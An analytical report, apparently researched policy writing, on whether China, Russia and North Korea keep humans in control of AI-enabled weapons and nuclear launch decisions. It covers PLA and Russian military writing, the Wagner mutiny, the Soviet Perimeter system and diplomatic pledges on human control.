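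Readers disagree about how much weight the essay deserves. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). According to the same post, some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Still, the essay shows that a writer can discuss loss of control in one of the Party's most authoritative journals, so fear of censorship is unlikely to be why PLA writers seldom argue that AI might escape human control and threaten the Party along with everyone else.

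### Reading what censors allow

Much of this evidence comes from people who can't write freely, so it needs careful reading. Lim notes that nothing appears in PLA Daily without authorisation. A single article there is weak evidence of what its author privately believes, but hundreds that repeat the same position show what the institution is prepared to endorse. Bresnick thinks experts who write in specialist journals are unlikely to mislead on purpose, because they write mainly for other Chinese experts. But many of them have no access to secret programmes, and he warns that censorship and self-censorship may have removed some opinions from his sample.

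Chinese military writers often make sensitive points indirectly. According to Metcalf, a PLA researcher who worries about accountability for autonomous weapons will summarise Western scholars who share that worry, because only the Party may recommend policy. One article from the National University of Defense Technology on the ethics of such weapons cited only publications from outside China. Rong and Hu make much of their case by citing foreigners such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The PLA writers Bresnick discusses used a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at an air base in Nevada to show that AI systems are vulnerable.

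Chinese comments on foreign wars can be hard to interpret. In an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that the use of AI for target recognition and decision support in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare (Trivium China, 2026). He could have meant that China should fear such weapons or that it should buy them. Hong's reference to civilians killed by American drones may likewise be a warning to the PLA about its own drones, ordinary criticism of the United States, or both.

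This way of reading can go too far, because if every foreign example is read as a hidden warning about the PLA, no article could count as evidence that its author was unworried. Bresnick treats recommendations for new technology as signs of present weakness, since criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. That is often reasonable, but people also recommend technology they want to sell. One of his most critical sources on Chinese sensors was the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

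Lim found well over a hundred articles in PLA Daily that discuss AI and data integrity together, but none that mentions how the purges might encourage officers to falsify data. He accepts that the writers may not see the connection, or may see it but be unable to publish it because they would be blaming Xi's own campaign. Open sources can't settle which is true. He argues that either is bad for the PLA, since an army that can't name a problem in its own press can't debate it there or develop a doctrine to deal with it. Officers might still discuss it in classified meetings, which his evidence doesn't cover.

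This problem affects procurement notices less, because a unit has to describe the software it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, identifies requests from 2023 and 2024 for tools to support commanders' decisions. The newspaper's position allows such tools as long as a commander makes the final choice. But a notice can't show whether a commander will question the tool's advice or approve whatever it recommends.

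The PLA's operational orders would settle that question if they specified which weapons may attack without approval, in what area and for how long, and who can stop them. The United States publishes at least its general policy on such weapons, but Metcalf writes that the PLA treats its specific plans for new technologies as state secrets. A brigade could have orders to let a swarm choose its own targets for an hour within a marked stretch of sea, even while PLA Daily publishes articles saying that commanders make the final decision.

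## What do Russian command practice and military writing say?

A Russian regiment, unlike a Chinese one, has a single commander, who has authority over everything the unit does and answers for it. This principle is called one-man command (*edinonachalie*). At first, the Bolsheviks required a Party commissar to countersign officers' orders, because many early Red Army officers had served the tsar. Stalin gave commissars this power again during the purge of 1937 and after the German invasion in 1941. He took it away for good in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, probably because he now needed capable commanders more than he feared them.

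Today's political officers are weaker than those commissars. In 2018 Vladimir Putin restored the Main Military-Political Directorate, whose Soviet predecessor disappeared in 1991. It oversees deputy commanders responsible for political education, morale and loyalty in their units. These deputies rank below the commander, so a Russian general who refused an order, as General Xu did in 1989, would have no commissar of equal authority beside him.

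Russia's rulers therefore rely mainly on agencies outside the army to guard against it. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency, keeps counterintelligence officers in military units, where they recruit informers and report to the FSB rather than the defence ministry. Putin created the National Guard in 2016, put it under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, and made it answer directly to the president. A separate service protects the president and the Kremlin. This arrangement resembles the parallel armies and overlapping security agencies of Iraq and Syria.

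The General Staff plans and directs military operations. Its chief is a career soldier, but Putin has repeatedly chosen defence ministers from outside the army, which makes it harder for any one general to control both operations and the defence budget.

### The Wagner mutiny

A ruler who keeps several armed forces has to worry about each of them. The Wagner Group was nominally a private company, run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, but the Russian state funded and armed it. By the spring of 2023 it had tens of thousands of fighters in Ukraine, many of them recruited from prisons. Prigozhin publicly accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. In June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence.

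On 24 June Prigozhin's men took over the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which the army ran much of the war, and sent an armoured column towards Moscow. They shot down several military aircraft, including an airborne command post, and killed more than ten airmen. On the ground they met little resistance. The column was, by his account, 200 kilometres from the capital when he accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned back.

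Hardly any army units joined Prigozhin's mutiny or fought to stop it. Some may have been unwilling to shoot at men who had been their allies a week earlier, and others were probably just unprepared. A ruler could conclude that he needs weapons that don't depend on soldiers' willingness to fight. Armed drones under Putin's direct command could have hit a column on an open motorway without any soldier having to confront it.

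Drones that chose their own targets would have been much less useful against the Wagner mutiny, because Wagner drove the same tanks and air-defence vehicles as the army. Software that recognised targets by type could not have told a mutineer's tank from a loyal one, so a person had to identify the right column. In a mutiny, as in a protest in the capital, the ruler is better served by machines that a few trusted people control.

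Putin's actual response was much more traditional. Zolotov announced within days that the National Guard would receive heavy weapons, and a law soon allowed it. A decree required members of volunteer units to swear an oath to Russia. General Sergei Surovikin, who had worked closely with Wagner, lost command of the air force. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August.

The mutiny is a test of the idea that regime security favours human control, because a regime with that motive might tighten its rules on autonomous weapons after a coup scare. No such change is publicly known. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) dates the armed forces' policy on AI weapons to July 2022, 11 months before the mutiny. Russia has since moved towards more autonomy at the front, if CSIS (2026) is right that it has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. This is only weak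 evidence against the idea, since the mutineers didn't use autonomous weapons and Moscow may have changed its rules in secret. But the mutiny gave Putin a very good reason to guard against armed threats to the capital, and every measure he is known to have taken concerned people rather than autonomous weapons.

### A commander inside an automated system

Soviet engineers began to automate military command in the 1950s, alongside the missile programme. The military analyst Pavel Luzin writes in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* that by the 1980s they had built systems for the air force, navy and army. Production was limited, and for two decades after the Soviet collapse Russian forces hardly relied on such systems in their campaigns.

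CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, published in March 2026, describes Russia's continuing plan for a single digital system that links sensors, commanders and weapons. The system would collect and display data, evaluate and pass on orders and targeting instructions, and keep a record of everything. Its central purpose is to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it.

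Suppose a radar detects an approaching aircraft. Without automation, the radar crew telephones headquarters, a staff officer plots the position on a map, the commander decides, and the order goes back by telephone. With automation, the aircraft appears at once on screens at every level up to Moscow. Software suggests which battery should fire, but the commander still approves the choice, and the approval reaches the battery in seconds.

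This matters for Robert Work's hypothesis about authoritarian regimes because his evidence was a Soviet plan, from the same tradition, that he described as running without people. Russian military writers mostly describe more limited automation. Major General Vasily Burenok, the president of Russia's academy of rocket and artillery sciences, wrote in 2021 that command automation was so far only a tool for preparing information for the commander. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews his article, which appeared in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the General Staff's main journal. The best-known apparent exception is Perimeter, the system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if the leadership is destroyed.

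Automation can still change which commander decides. Defense One (2021) reported that the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow houses the military's supercomputers and is its key communications node in a crisis. According to Luzin, the centre directly managed the journey of Russian peacekeepers from their base in the Volga region to an airfield in the autumn of 2020, before their flight to Nagorno-Karabakh. This put Moscow in charge of a move that a colonel could surely have organised.

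Luzin expects a unified system to keep pushing information and responsibility upwards until the centre has more than it can handle. The pace of Russian strikes supports his view. A Russian officer cited by CSIS says that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day, or one every five minutes.

Luzin warns that lower-ranking officers might follow the software's recommendations mechanically so that nobody can blame them, or ignore them on the grounds that the software's designers know nothing about real battles. Following them mechanically is worse for human control, because it leaves the officer in the loop only formally.

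Luzin says that Russia's elite and the designers of its command systems share a late Soviet belief that social processes can be fully managed. This belief might also explain the appeal of automated central command, even if leaders had no fear of coups, because a leader who thinks a good enough system can manage an economy will probably think one can manage a battle.

### Automation and "intellectualization"

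Russian writers distinguish automation from what they call "intellectualization". An automated system follows rules written in advance, while an intellectualized one can make decisions with incomplete information as the situation changes, and can learn and adapt. According to Fink, Burenok also includes a system's ability to reprogram itself for situations its designers did not anticipate. He complains of a "fashionable tendency" in Russia to call any system with a simple control program AI.

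By this standard, a gun that fires at anything approaching faster than a set speed is automated, however deadly it is, and so is a computer that assigns missiles to targets by a fixed formula. A drone that learned from failed attacks and changed its own tactics would be intellectualized. The Russian distinction is about how predictable the machine is. It doesn't separate weapons under human control from those without it, since even an automated weapon may need no human once somebody switches it on.

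Burenok's concern is unpredictability. He ends his article by warning that letting any system, however perfect, plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is a very risky path whose consequences nobody fully understands. This is close to Elsa Kania's argument that a centralised military will hesitate to trust machines it can't predict. But Burenok says that the designer "and all of humanity" take the risk, and he doesn't say that it is greater for Russia's leaders than for any other country's.

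He also thinks that a weapon is easier to automate than a headquarters, because a weapon has a narrow task. Situations in war don't repeat themselves, so in his view nobody can write algorithms for every decision a commander may face. This technical argument supports keeping human commanders much more than it supports keeping soldiers to aim weapons.

Colonel Evgeny Glukhov, a military lawyer, took up Burenok's distinction in an August 2022 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, translated in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). He describes AI weapons as machines that receive only a final goal from the operator, then analyse, decide and act without checking with anyone. He complains that Russian law regulates the use of handguns in more detail than the use of such machines. He wants rules because the machine's independent actions will have legal consequences for people. A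 lawyer in any army could make this argument about responsibility.

### AI forecasts, the commander decides

CSIS bases its account of Russian doctrine on official military journals, public statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. In the planned command system, AI would forecast the course of a battle, including how far and how fast troops would advance and how many they would lose. It would then draw up alternative plans. For example, one route might gain five kilometres a day with 200 casualties, and another three kilometres a day with 80. The commander would choose between them and be responsible for the result.

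*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that defence ministry officials publicly maintain that the final decision always belongs to the human commander. Some ministry researchers support this position by arguing that a commander's lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle". A neural network, they say, learns from a sample limited by its experts' knowledge and by official manuals, so it will miss the resourceful and risky solutions that people find under stress.

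That would be a lasting reason for human command if it were true, but it is a claim about what computers can do, and later systems could disprove it. Bendett finds other Russian writers who already expect AI to take over creative work that people consider distinctly human. He also notes that in 2023 Russian military academics had published little about generative AI such as ChatGPT, so the argument in the journals was mostly about older technology.

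The commander's authority may be safe for now largely because the software is poor. Russian specialists cited by CSIS rate their tools for analysing images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-step scale of technical readiness, but rate tools for understanding text, on which advice to headquarters depends, at only 1 to 3. Russian commanders spend over 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, so they would probably want such a tool to help with paperwork first.

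The ministry's other problems are not specific to dictatorships. Its research institutes date from Soviet times and are better at missiles than at software. Developers often start work without knowing what users need, because officials still collect that information with paper questionnaires. Luzin found that the ministry's main institute for automated command was advertising a job for an applied mathematics researcher at $404 to $538 a month. A military with these difficulties would leave decisions to people even if its ruler wanted machines to make them.

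### The case for robots that decide

Some Russian writers and officials do expect machines to fight on their own. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024. It finds a widespread prediction in the Russian articles that robots will fill future battlefields on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The most advanced would be fully autonomous, choosing and attacking targets independently, and would work in swarms. Several of the articles it cites for this come from *Voennaya Mysl*.

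Russia wants military robots to reduce casualties and to replace expensive equipment and scarce specialists. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, adds that Russia has a very long border to patrol, a declining number of military personnel and a smaller defence budget than its rivals. In 2014 the defence ministry set a goal that by 2025 robotic systems, some of them partly or fully autonomous, should make up 30% of combat power. In 2019 one of the ministry's research institutes proposed allowing Russian combat robots to attack. In 2021 Shoigu, then defence minister, announced that Russia had begun to produce robots able to fight autonomously.

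The strongest argument on this side is speed, and the defenders of the commander don't really answer it. Burenok shows that AI may be unpredictable, and Glukhov shows that someone must be responsible for it, but neither point addresses how long a commander takes to decide. If an enemy swarm can find and attack a battery in 20 seconds, requiring a major to approve each reply may prevent the battery from replying. Bendett adds that as war speeds up, an operator may be unable to make the correct final decision. Some of the experts he cites think the Russian military intends to move entirely from human to machine decision-making.

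However, much of this writing consists of forecasts, and predicting that robots will decide is different from arguing that they should. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russian military writers expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and have pointed out the ethical and legal risks since the early 2020s.

Officials who want robots to replace soldiers may still want people to command the robots. Bendett quotes the deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as predicting in 2020 that faster and more accurate machines would replace human fighters. Nadibaidze names the foundation's deputy head that year as Vitaly Davydov, and reports him saying that people would always have to set the machines' tasks and control their actions. The two accounts probably refer to the same man. If so, the official who made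 this well-known prediction of robot war also wanted to keep humans in control.

Shoigu's announcement needs similar caution. By Burenok's standard, a robot that follows a fixed program is only automated, but a minister promoting new weapons has no reason to observe that distinction. Nadibaidze notes that Russian diplomats were telling the UN at the time that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. At the UN, Russia accepts that humans must stay responsible but wants each state to choose its own form of control, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026).

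### Loyalty or reliability?

Russian authors who defend the commander's role write about unreliable software, human experience and legal responsibility. Puranen and Kukkola identify seven core assumptions in Russian writing on military AI, on subjects such as robots, command, information superiority and nuclear deterrence, but none concerns the army's loyalty. Their sample extends 16 months past the Wagner mutiny, though most of the Russian articles they cite predate it. They were looking for views on how AI changes warfare, so they might have left out a passing remark about political control.

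Censorship may explain part of this silence, as with China's PLA Daily. But the General Staff's journal publishes lengthy discussions of the overthrow of governments, though only when foreigners are behind it.

In *Voennaya Mysl* in June 2022, Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two fellow officers discussed "colour revolutions", a Russian term for popular uprisings that Moscow blames on the West. They treated the unrest in Kazakhstan that January as an attempted coup. They predicted that future attackers would strike a state's political leadership first and its armed forces last, and would put soldiers under massive psychological pressure to act in certain ways. Later in the article, which CNA has translated, they welcomed AI as a source of fast and accurate decisions.

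They make neither of two possible arguments about regime security. One is that an enemy can frighten or persuade a soldier but not a drone, which would favour machines. The other is that an enemy might seize control of autonomous weapons and turn them on the leadership, which would favour keeping people in charge. They don't make this second argument even though they observe that more complex command systems have more vulnerable points. Fear of the censor is not a very convincing explanation for leaving the arguments out, since both would have blamed a foreign enemy.

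When Russian military writers connect AI with political control, they are usually discussing information, where regime security is a reason to use more AI. Puranen and Kukkola describe articles that propose AI-assisted "control centres" to protect the national information space and also present AI as a way to influence people through it.

Luzin comes closest to linking the army's loyalty with AI. He lists the political leadership's distrust of the armed forces, and distrust within the military hierarchy, among the main factors that affect AI's prospects there. But he is a critic of the system, writing for an independent website, and he doesn't say that distrust makes anyone insist on human control. In his best example, the trucks that Moscow steered to an airfield, a decision moved from one human to another. The evidence that Russia's military keeps humans in control to protect the regime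 is therefore weak, and weaker than the evidence that its rulers distrust their generals.

Some recent steps are consistent with a ruler wanting to control AI himself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia is setting up a National AI Headquarters above the ministries and a commission under the president. But the headquarters is meant to coordinate AI across regions and economic sectors, and a government might create one simply because it thought it was falling behind. Putin has said that AI could assist a president but could not be one, because it has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience (Nadibaidze). He has not publicly applied this reasoning to drone operators.

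Chinese military writers say as little about loyalty as Russian ones, but they expect more from the technology. Puranen and Kukkola find that Chinese writers look forward to "hybrid intelligence", in which humans and AI command together. Two of them imagine artificial general intelligence eventually commanding whole formations. Russian writers generally give AI a supporting role and do not endorse shared command. They also look less far ahead and treat AI more as a threat to Russia's position than as a chance to overtake the United States.

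The PLA is under closer political supervision than the Russian military, yet its writers are more willing to imagine machines in command. We would expect the reverse if close supervision made militaries insist on keeping humans in command. Puranen and Kukkola suggest other explanations for the difference, such as China's position as a rising power and the influence of Cold War ideas in Russia. People who write journal articles don't set policy, so the comparison can't rule out a political motive among the leaders. But CNAS finds Russian thinking on military AI consistent with that of other major powers, so little about it needs a specifically authoritarian explanation.

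Russia's technical lag is a simpler reason for its caution. Russian AI is years behind the West's and depends on smuggled chips, according to Sokolov in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. That reason will weaken as the software improves, and CSIS expects Russian engineers to improve it by adapting foreign models that anyone can download. CNAS adds that Moscow may take greater risks with AI the further behind it feels. The Russians themselves rate the technology as close to ready for choosing a drone's target, but nowhere near ready for choosing a general's plan.

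## Do authoritarian states keep humans in the nuclear launch decision?

Soviet engineers came closest to handing a commander's decision to a machine in nuclear command, the one area where a mistake could destroy the country. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Its design is good evidence of how much a dictatorship trusts its officers compared with its machines, because every ruler cares who can start a nuclear war.

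### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of armed forces, calls the basic difficulty of nuclear command the "always/never" problem. Leaders want their weapons always to fire when they give the order and never to fire otherwise. Steps that help with one usually hurt the other. If a missile needs a code from the capital, for example, a rebellious colonel can't fire it, but neither can a loyal one after an attack has destroyed the capital.

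Suppose a ruler has 20 missile commanders who can fire on their own authority, each with a 0.1% chance of launching without orders in a given year. The chance that at least one will do so is about 2% a year. If only the ruler has the code, that risk almost disappears, but an enemy who kills him quickly enough can prevent any retaliation. Feaver therefore expects leaders who distrust their officers to hold launch authority tightly, and leaders who fear a sudden attack to delegate it. An autocrat who worries about coups and has a powerful nuclear enemy feels both pressures.

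Democracies have the same problem, and some have delegated considerable authority to launch. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Each new British prime minister writes a sealed letter telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The crews can fire without a code from London, so Britain relies on its officers' loyalty to prevent an unauthorised launch. A ruler who has split up his army because he fears it would probably not accept that arrangement.

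An officer's discretion can also protect leaders from errors in their own warning systems. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recall 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. If he had, the Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. Petrov's judgment served the "never" side of the problem by helping to prevent a mistaken launch. In a real attack, the same judgment could have prevented the leadership from responding.

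### Perimeter, step by step

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders had reason to fear that an attack might kill them before they could respond. American submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes, as could the Pershing II missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in 1983.

The best account of their answer is *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the American journalist David Hoffman. At an event recorded in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Hoffman explained that he relied heavily on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee staff who took detailed notes on arms decisions. Hoffman also drew on Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had the job of perfecting Perimeter. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system that Yarynich worked on as "partially automatic". It worked roughly as follows:

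1. The leadership turns the system on. If leaders fear that an attack is under way, they give what Hoffman calls the "permission sanction", according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Duty officers go to a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists ground shock, light and air pressure as the signs, and Schwartz and Horowitz add radiation.
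3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. A working link means that someone in Moscow can still decide, so the duty crew gets no authority to launch.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and launch authority passes to the crew in the bunker. Beudot puts the crew at three officers.
5. If the crew decides to launch, special command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to all the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles then fire even if the soldiers in their own silos are dead.

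Machines determine whether the crew receives authority to launch (step 4), but people decide whether to activate the system and whether to use the authority it gives them. Yarynich told Hoffman that an officer in that position might well refuse, because destroying the other half of the world would be pointless, and that he himself would not have launched.

Step 5 is much more automated. In an ordinary launch, hundreds of officers have to pass on the order and turn their keys. The command missiles bypass nearly all of them. The Soviet designers may have done this only because they expected those officers to be dead, but it also leaves only a handful of people who can refuse, which would suit a ruler who distrusted soldiers.

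According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, in which a computer would order the launch with nobody in the bunker, and rejected it as too dangerous. But declassified interviews with former Soviet officials, discussed in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a post on the writer Peter D. Smith's website, raise the possibility that the system was fully automatic. Some of those officials doubted that it was reliable, or even that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

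These accounts can't all be right. Hoffman's is better supported, because he had papers written at the time and the testimony of an officer who worked on the system. The officials may disagree because few of them knew more than part of a very secret project. For instance, a designer who had worked on a proposal for full automation might not have known whether his superiors adopted it.

Yarynich saw another advantage in the design. Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who received a warning like the one Petrov saw would have had a few minutes to choose between launching at once and perhaps never being able to. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because the bunker crew could still retaliate after his death if the warning was true. If it was false, no explosion would follow and nobody would launch. A partly automatic system could therefore give the leader more time to think, which is one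 of the things human control requires.

The rejection of full automation is weak evidence of a concern for regime security, because the bunker crew matters only once the leaders are dead and can no longer be overthrown. Like any government, the leaders had reason to dislike a computer that might start a nuclear war by accident. Regime security fits step 1 better, because by keeping the switch the leaders made sure that no crew could acquire launch authority in peacetime.

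Fear of a coup may also explain why Perimeter required evidence of a nuclear explosion as well as loss of contact with Moscow. During the coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev's telephone lines in Crimea, along with those of the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase. If loss of contact alone had been enough, the coup might have given three officers in a bunker the authority to start a nuclear war. An autocrat has a stronger reason than an elected president to insist on evidence of an explosion, since his own generals are more likely to cut him off, though no known document shows that the designers had coups in mind.

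Less is known about Perimeter's present state. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, told an interviewer that the system was working and that Russia had improved it. Warrior Maven points out that he did not explain either claim. The improvement could be a better radio or the removal of the crew. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that the system may still be active in some form. They add that the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not.

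### Chinese warheads and the Rocket Force

China long guarded against unauthorized use, the "never" half of Feaver's problem, by storing its warheads apart from its missiles. The PLA kept most of the warheads in a central complex in the Qinling Mountains and small numbers at regional missile bases. Only the top leadership could order troops to mount the warheads and fire. A brigade commander who wanted to start a nuclear war or threaten Beijing would have had no warheads for his missiles.

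This arrangement was slow, but China didn't need to retaliate quickly. It planned to survive a first strike and respond later, perhaps after days, with missiles the enemy had failed to find. Central storage therefore had little military disadvantage, and it also required little trust in officers. It is poor evidence of motive, because a leadership worried only about theft and accidents might have stored its warheads the same way.

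China's nuclear forces are growing and becoming quicker to use. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) estimates that China will go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. China has dug more than 300 new missile silos, and the Pentagon judged in December 2025 that it had probably loaded missiles into over 100 of them. An enemy can find a silo by satellite, so the missile inside is most useful if China can fire it before it is hit. The Pentagon believes that China is working towards the ability to do this, known as launch on warning. Chinese missile submarines also go on regular patrols, and they need to have their warheads aboard because they can't collect them from storage in Shaanxi when a war begins.

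Higher alert gives more officers custody of working nuclear weapons in peacetime. Many of these officers serve in China's Rocket Force, where Xi Jinping began his second purge. In July 2023 he made a navy officer, Wang Houbin, its commander and an air force officer its political commissar. Choosing outsiders for both posts suggests that Xi distrusted the force's whole senior staff. Wang himself was one of the nine officers the leadership expelled in October 2025.

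Xi could try to use technology to keep missiles ready to launch without having to trust the officers who handle them. Electronic locks can make a warhead unusable without a code from Beijing, even when it is mounted on a missile with a crew present. The missile force's automated command network, which lets top leaders bypass levels of command, could carry that code directly to a brigade. These systems would strengthen Xi's control by limiting what officers can do.

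But locks can't give Xi more time to decide. A missile from the United States takes about 30 minutes to reach China, and one from a nearby submarine may take half as long. After satellites have detected the launch and officers have checked the warning and reached him, he might have ten minutes or less. He would depend almost entirely on what the early-warning software showed, and on officers who may be afraid to tell him that it could be wrong. Even if he alone gave the order, the decision would not be fully under human control.

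There is no public evidence that China plans to let a machine order a launch. But the speed of the build-up counts against one version of the regime-security thesis. If Beijing were mainly worried about disloyal officers, the scandals in the Rocket Force should have slowed the move to higher alert, and they do not seem to have. Xi may trust the locks, or he may fear an American first strike more than his missile officers.

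### The Biden–Xi statement and what came after it

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). The Chinese account of the meeting contained the same commitment. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted making a public declaration on the subject, and for months had resisted any nuclear arms talks. Its earlier silence therefore probably reflected its general policy on arms control more than a wish to automate.

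Xi gave up very little by making the promise. Launch authority in China already belonged to the top leadership, and the promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to detect attacks, choose targets and recommend a response. The promise also doesn't specify which human must decide, so Xi could keep it while ordering a launch alone, through an automated network, with missile crews unable to stop it.

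Since then the two governments have returned to the subject several times, without clearly repeating the pledge:

- After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization" and that he had received a very positive response. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.
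- At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported, but he was speaking about AI in general. The official Chinese list of results in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a planned agreement on military crisis communication. It has no item on nuclear launch.
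- On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, quotes their statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first made in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither commitment concerns who, or what, makes the decision to launch.

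The nearest thing to a reaffirmation came the next day, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so if Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding is broader than the old one. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only his account, in which he did not mention nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person can be involved in a launch without having any say over it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

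Neither side has withdrawn the 2024 pledge, but no joint text since then appears to repeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as informal and would prefer a legally binding ban on automated launch that included more nuclear powers. They concede that other countries might be unable to verify such a ban, because inspectors would need to see the software, which no nuclear power is likely to share.

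### North Korea's automatic strike

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that goes much further than anything China or Russia has published. The law gives Kim Jong Un the power to make all decisions about nuclear weapons, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires North Korea to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

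Kim has an obvious reason to want this. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders if they use nuclear weapons, and a small country where one man makes the decisions is an inviting target. Kim faces both of Feaver's problems in an extreme form. He rules a highly personalist regime and has strong reason to fear an officer with a nuclear weapon, but his enemies can also plausibly hope to end a war by killing him.

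"Automatically" could mean that a computer would order the strike when its sensors reported an attack, or that officers have standing orders to launch if they lose contact with Kim. The reference to a plan decided in advance fits the second reading at least as well as the first, and standing orders are much easier to arrange than a reliable sensor network. In March 2023 North Korean media announced a computerised system for managing nuclear weapons, called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger", but did not reveal who or what could give the order if Kim were dead.

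Either version would be more dangerous than Perimeter. The Soviet system required evidence of a nuclear explosion, whereas the North Korean law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, so a conventional missile that destroyed a communications centre might be enough. Officers with standing orders would also have to tell an enemy attack from a palace coup that had cut Kim's telephone lines, and they would control the country's most powerful weapons while they decided.

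If Kim has issued such orders, he fears a decapitating strike more than he fears his own officers, at least in wartime. That would be strong evidence against the claim that personalist rulers always insist on central control. But the law is only stated policy, and Kim benefits if his enemies believe it. South Korean planners who think killing Kim would trigger a nuclear strike have good reason not to try, even if nobody in North Korea has the authority to launch one.

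### Would an automated threat work?

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how people respond when an aggressor makes this kind of threat. They reason that ordinary nuclear threats can be hard to believe. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that intervened, NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation and Putin could always change his mind. Putin could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer programmed to launch regardless of the risk of retaliation.

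In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Putin promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to three groups:

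| Group | Effect on the perceived chance of a Russian launch | Effect on willingness to defy Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of the UK Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions | About nine points lower |

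In the first group, 20% of people strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary one. The second group saw weaker wording that didn't explain that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effects at 9 to 13 points and call them "meaningful but modest". Many people were willing to defy Putin whether the threat was automated or ordinary.

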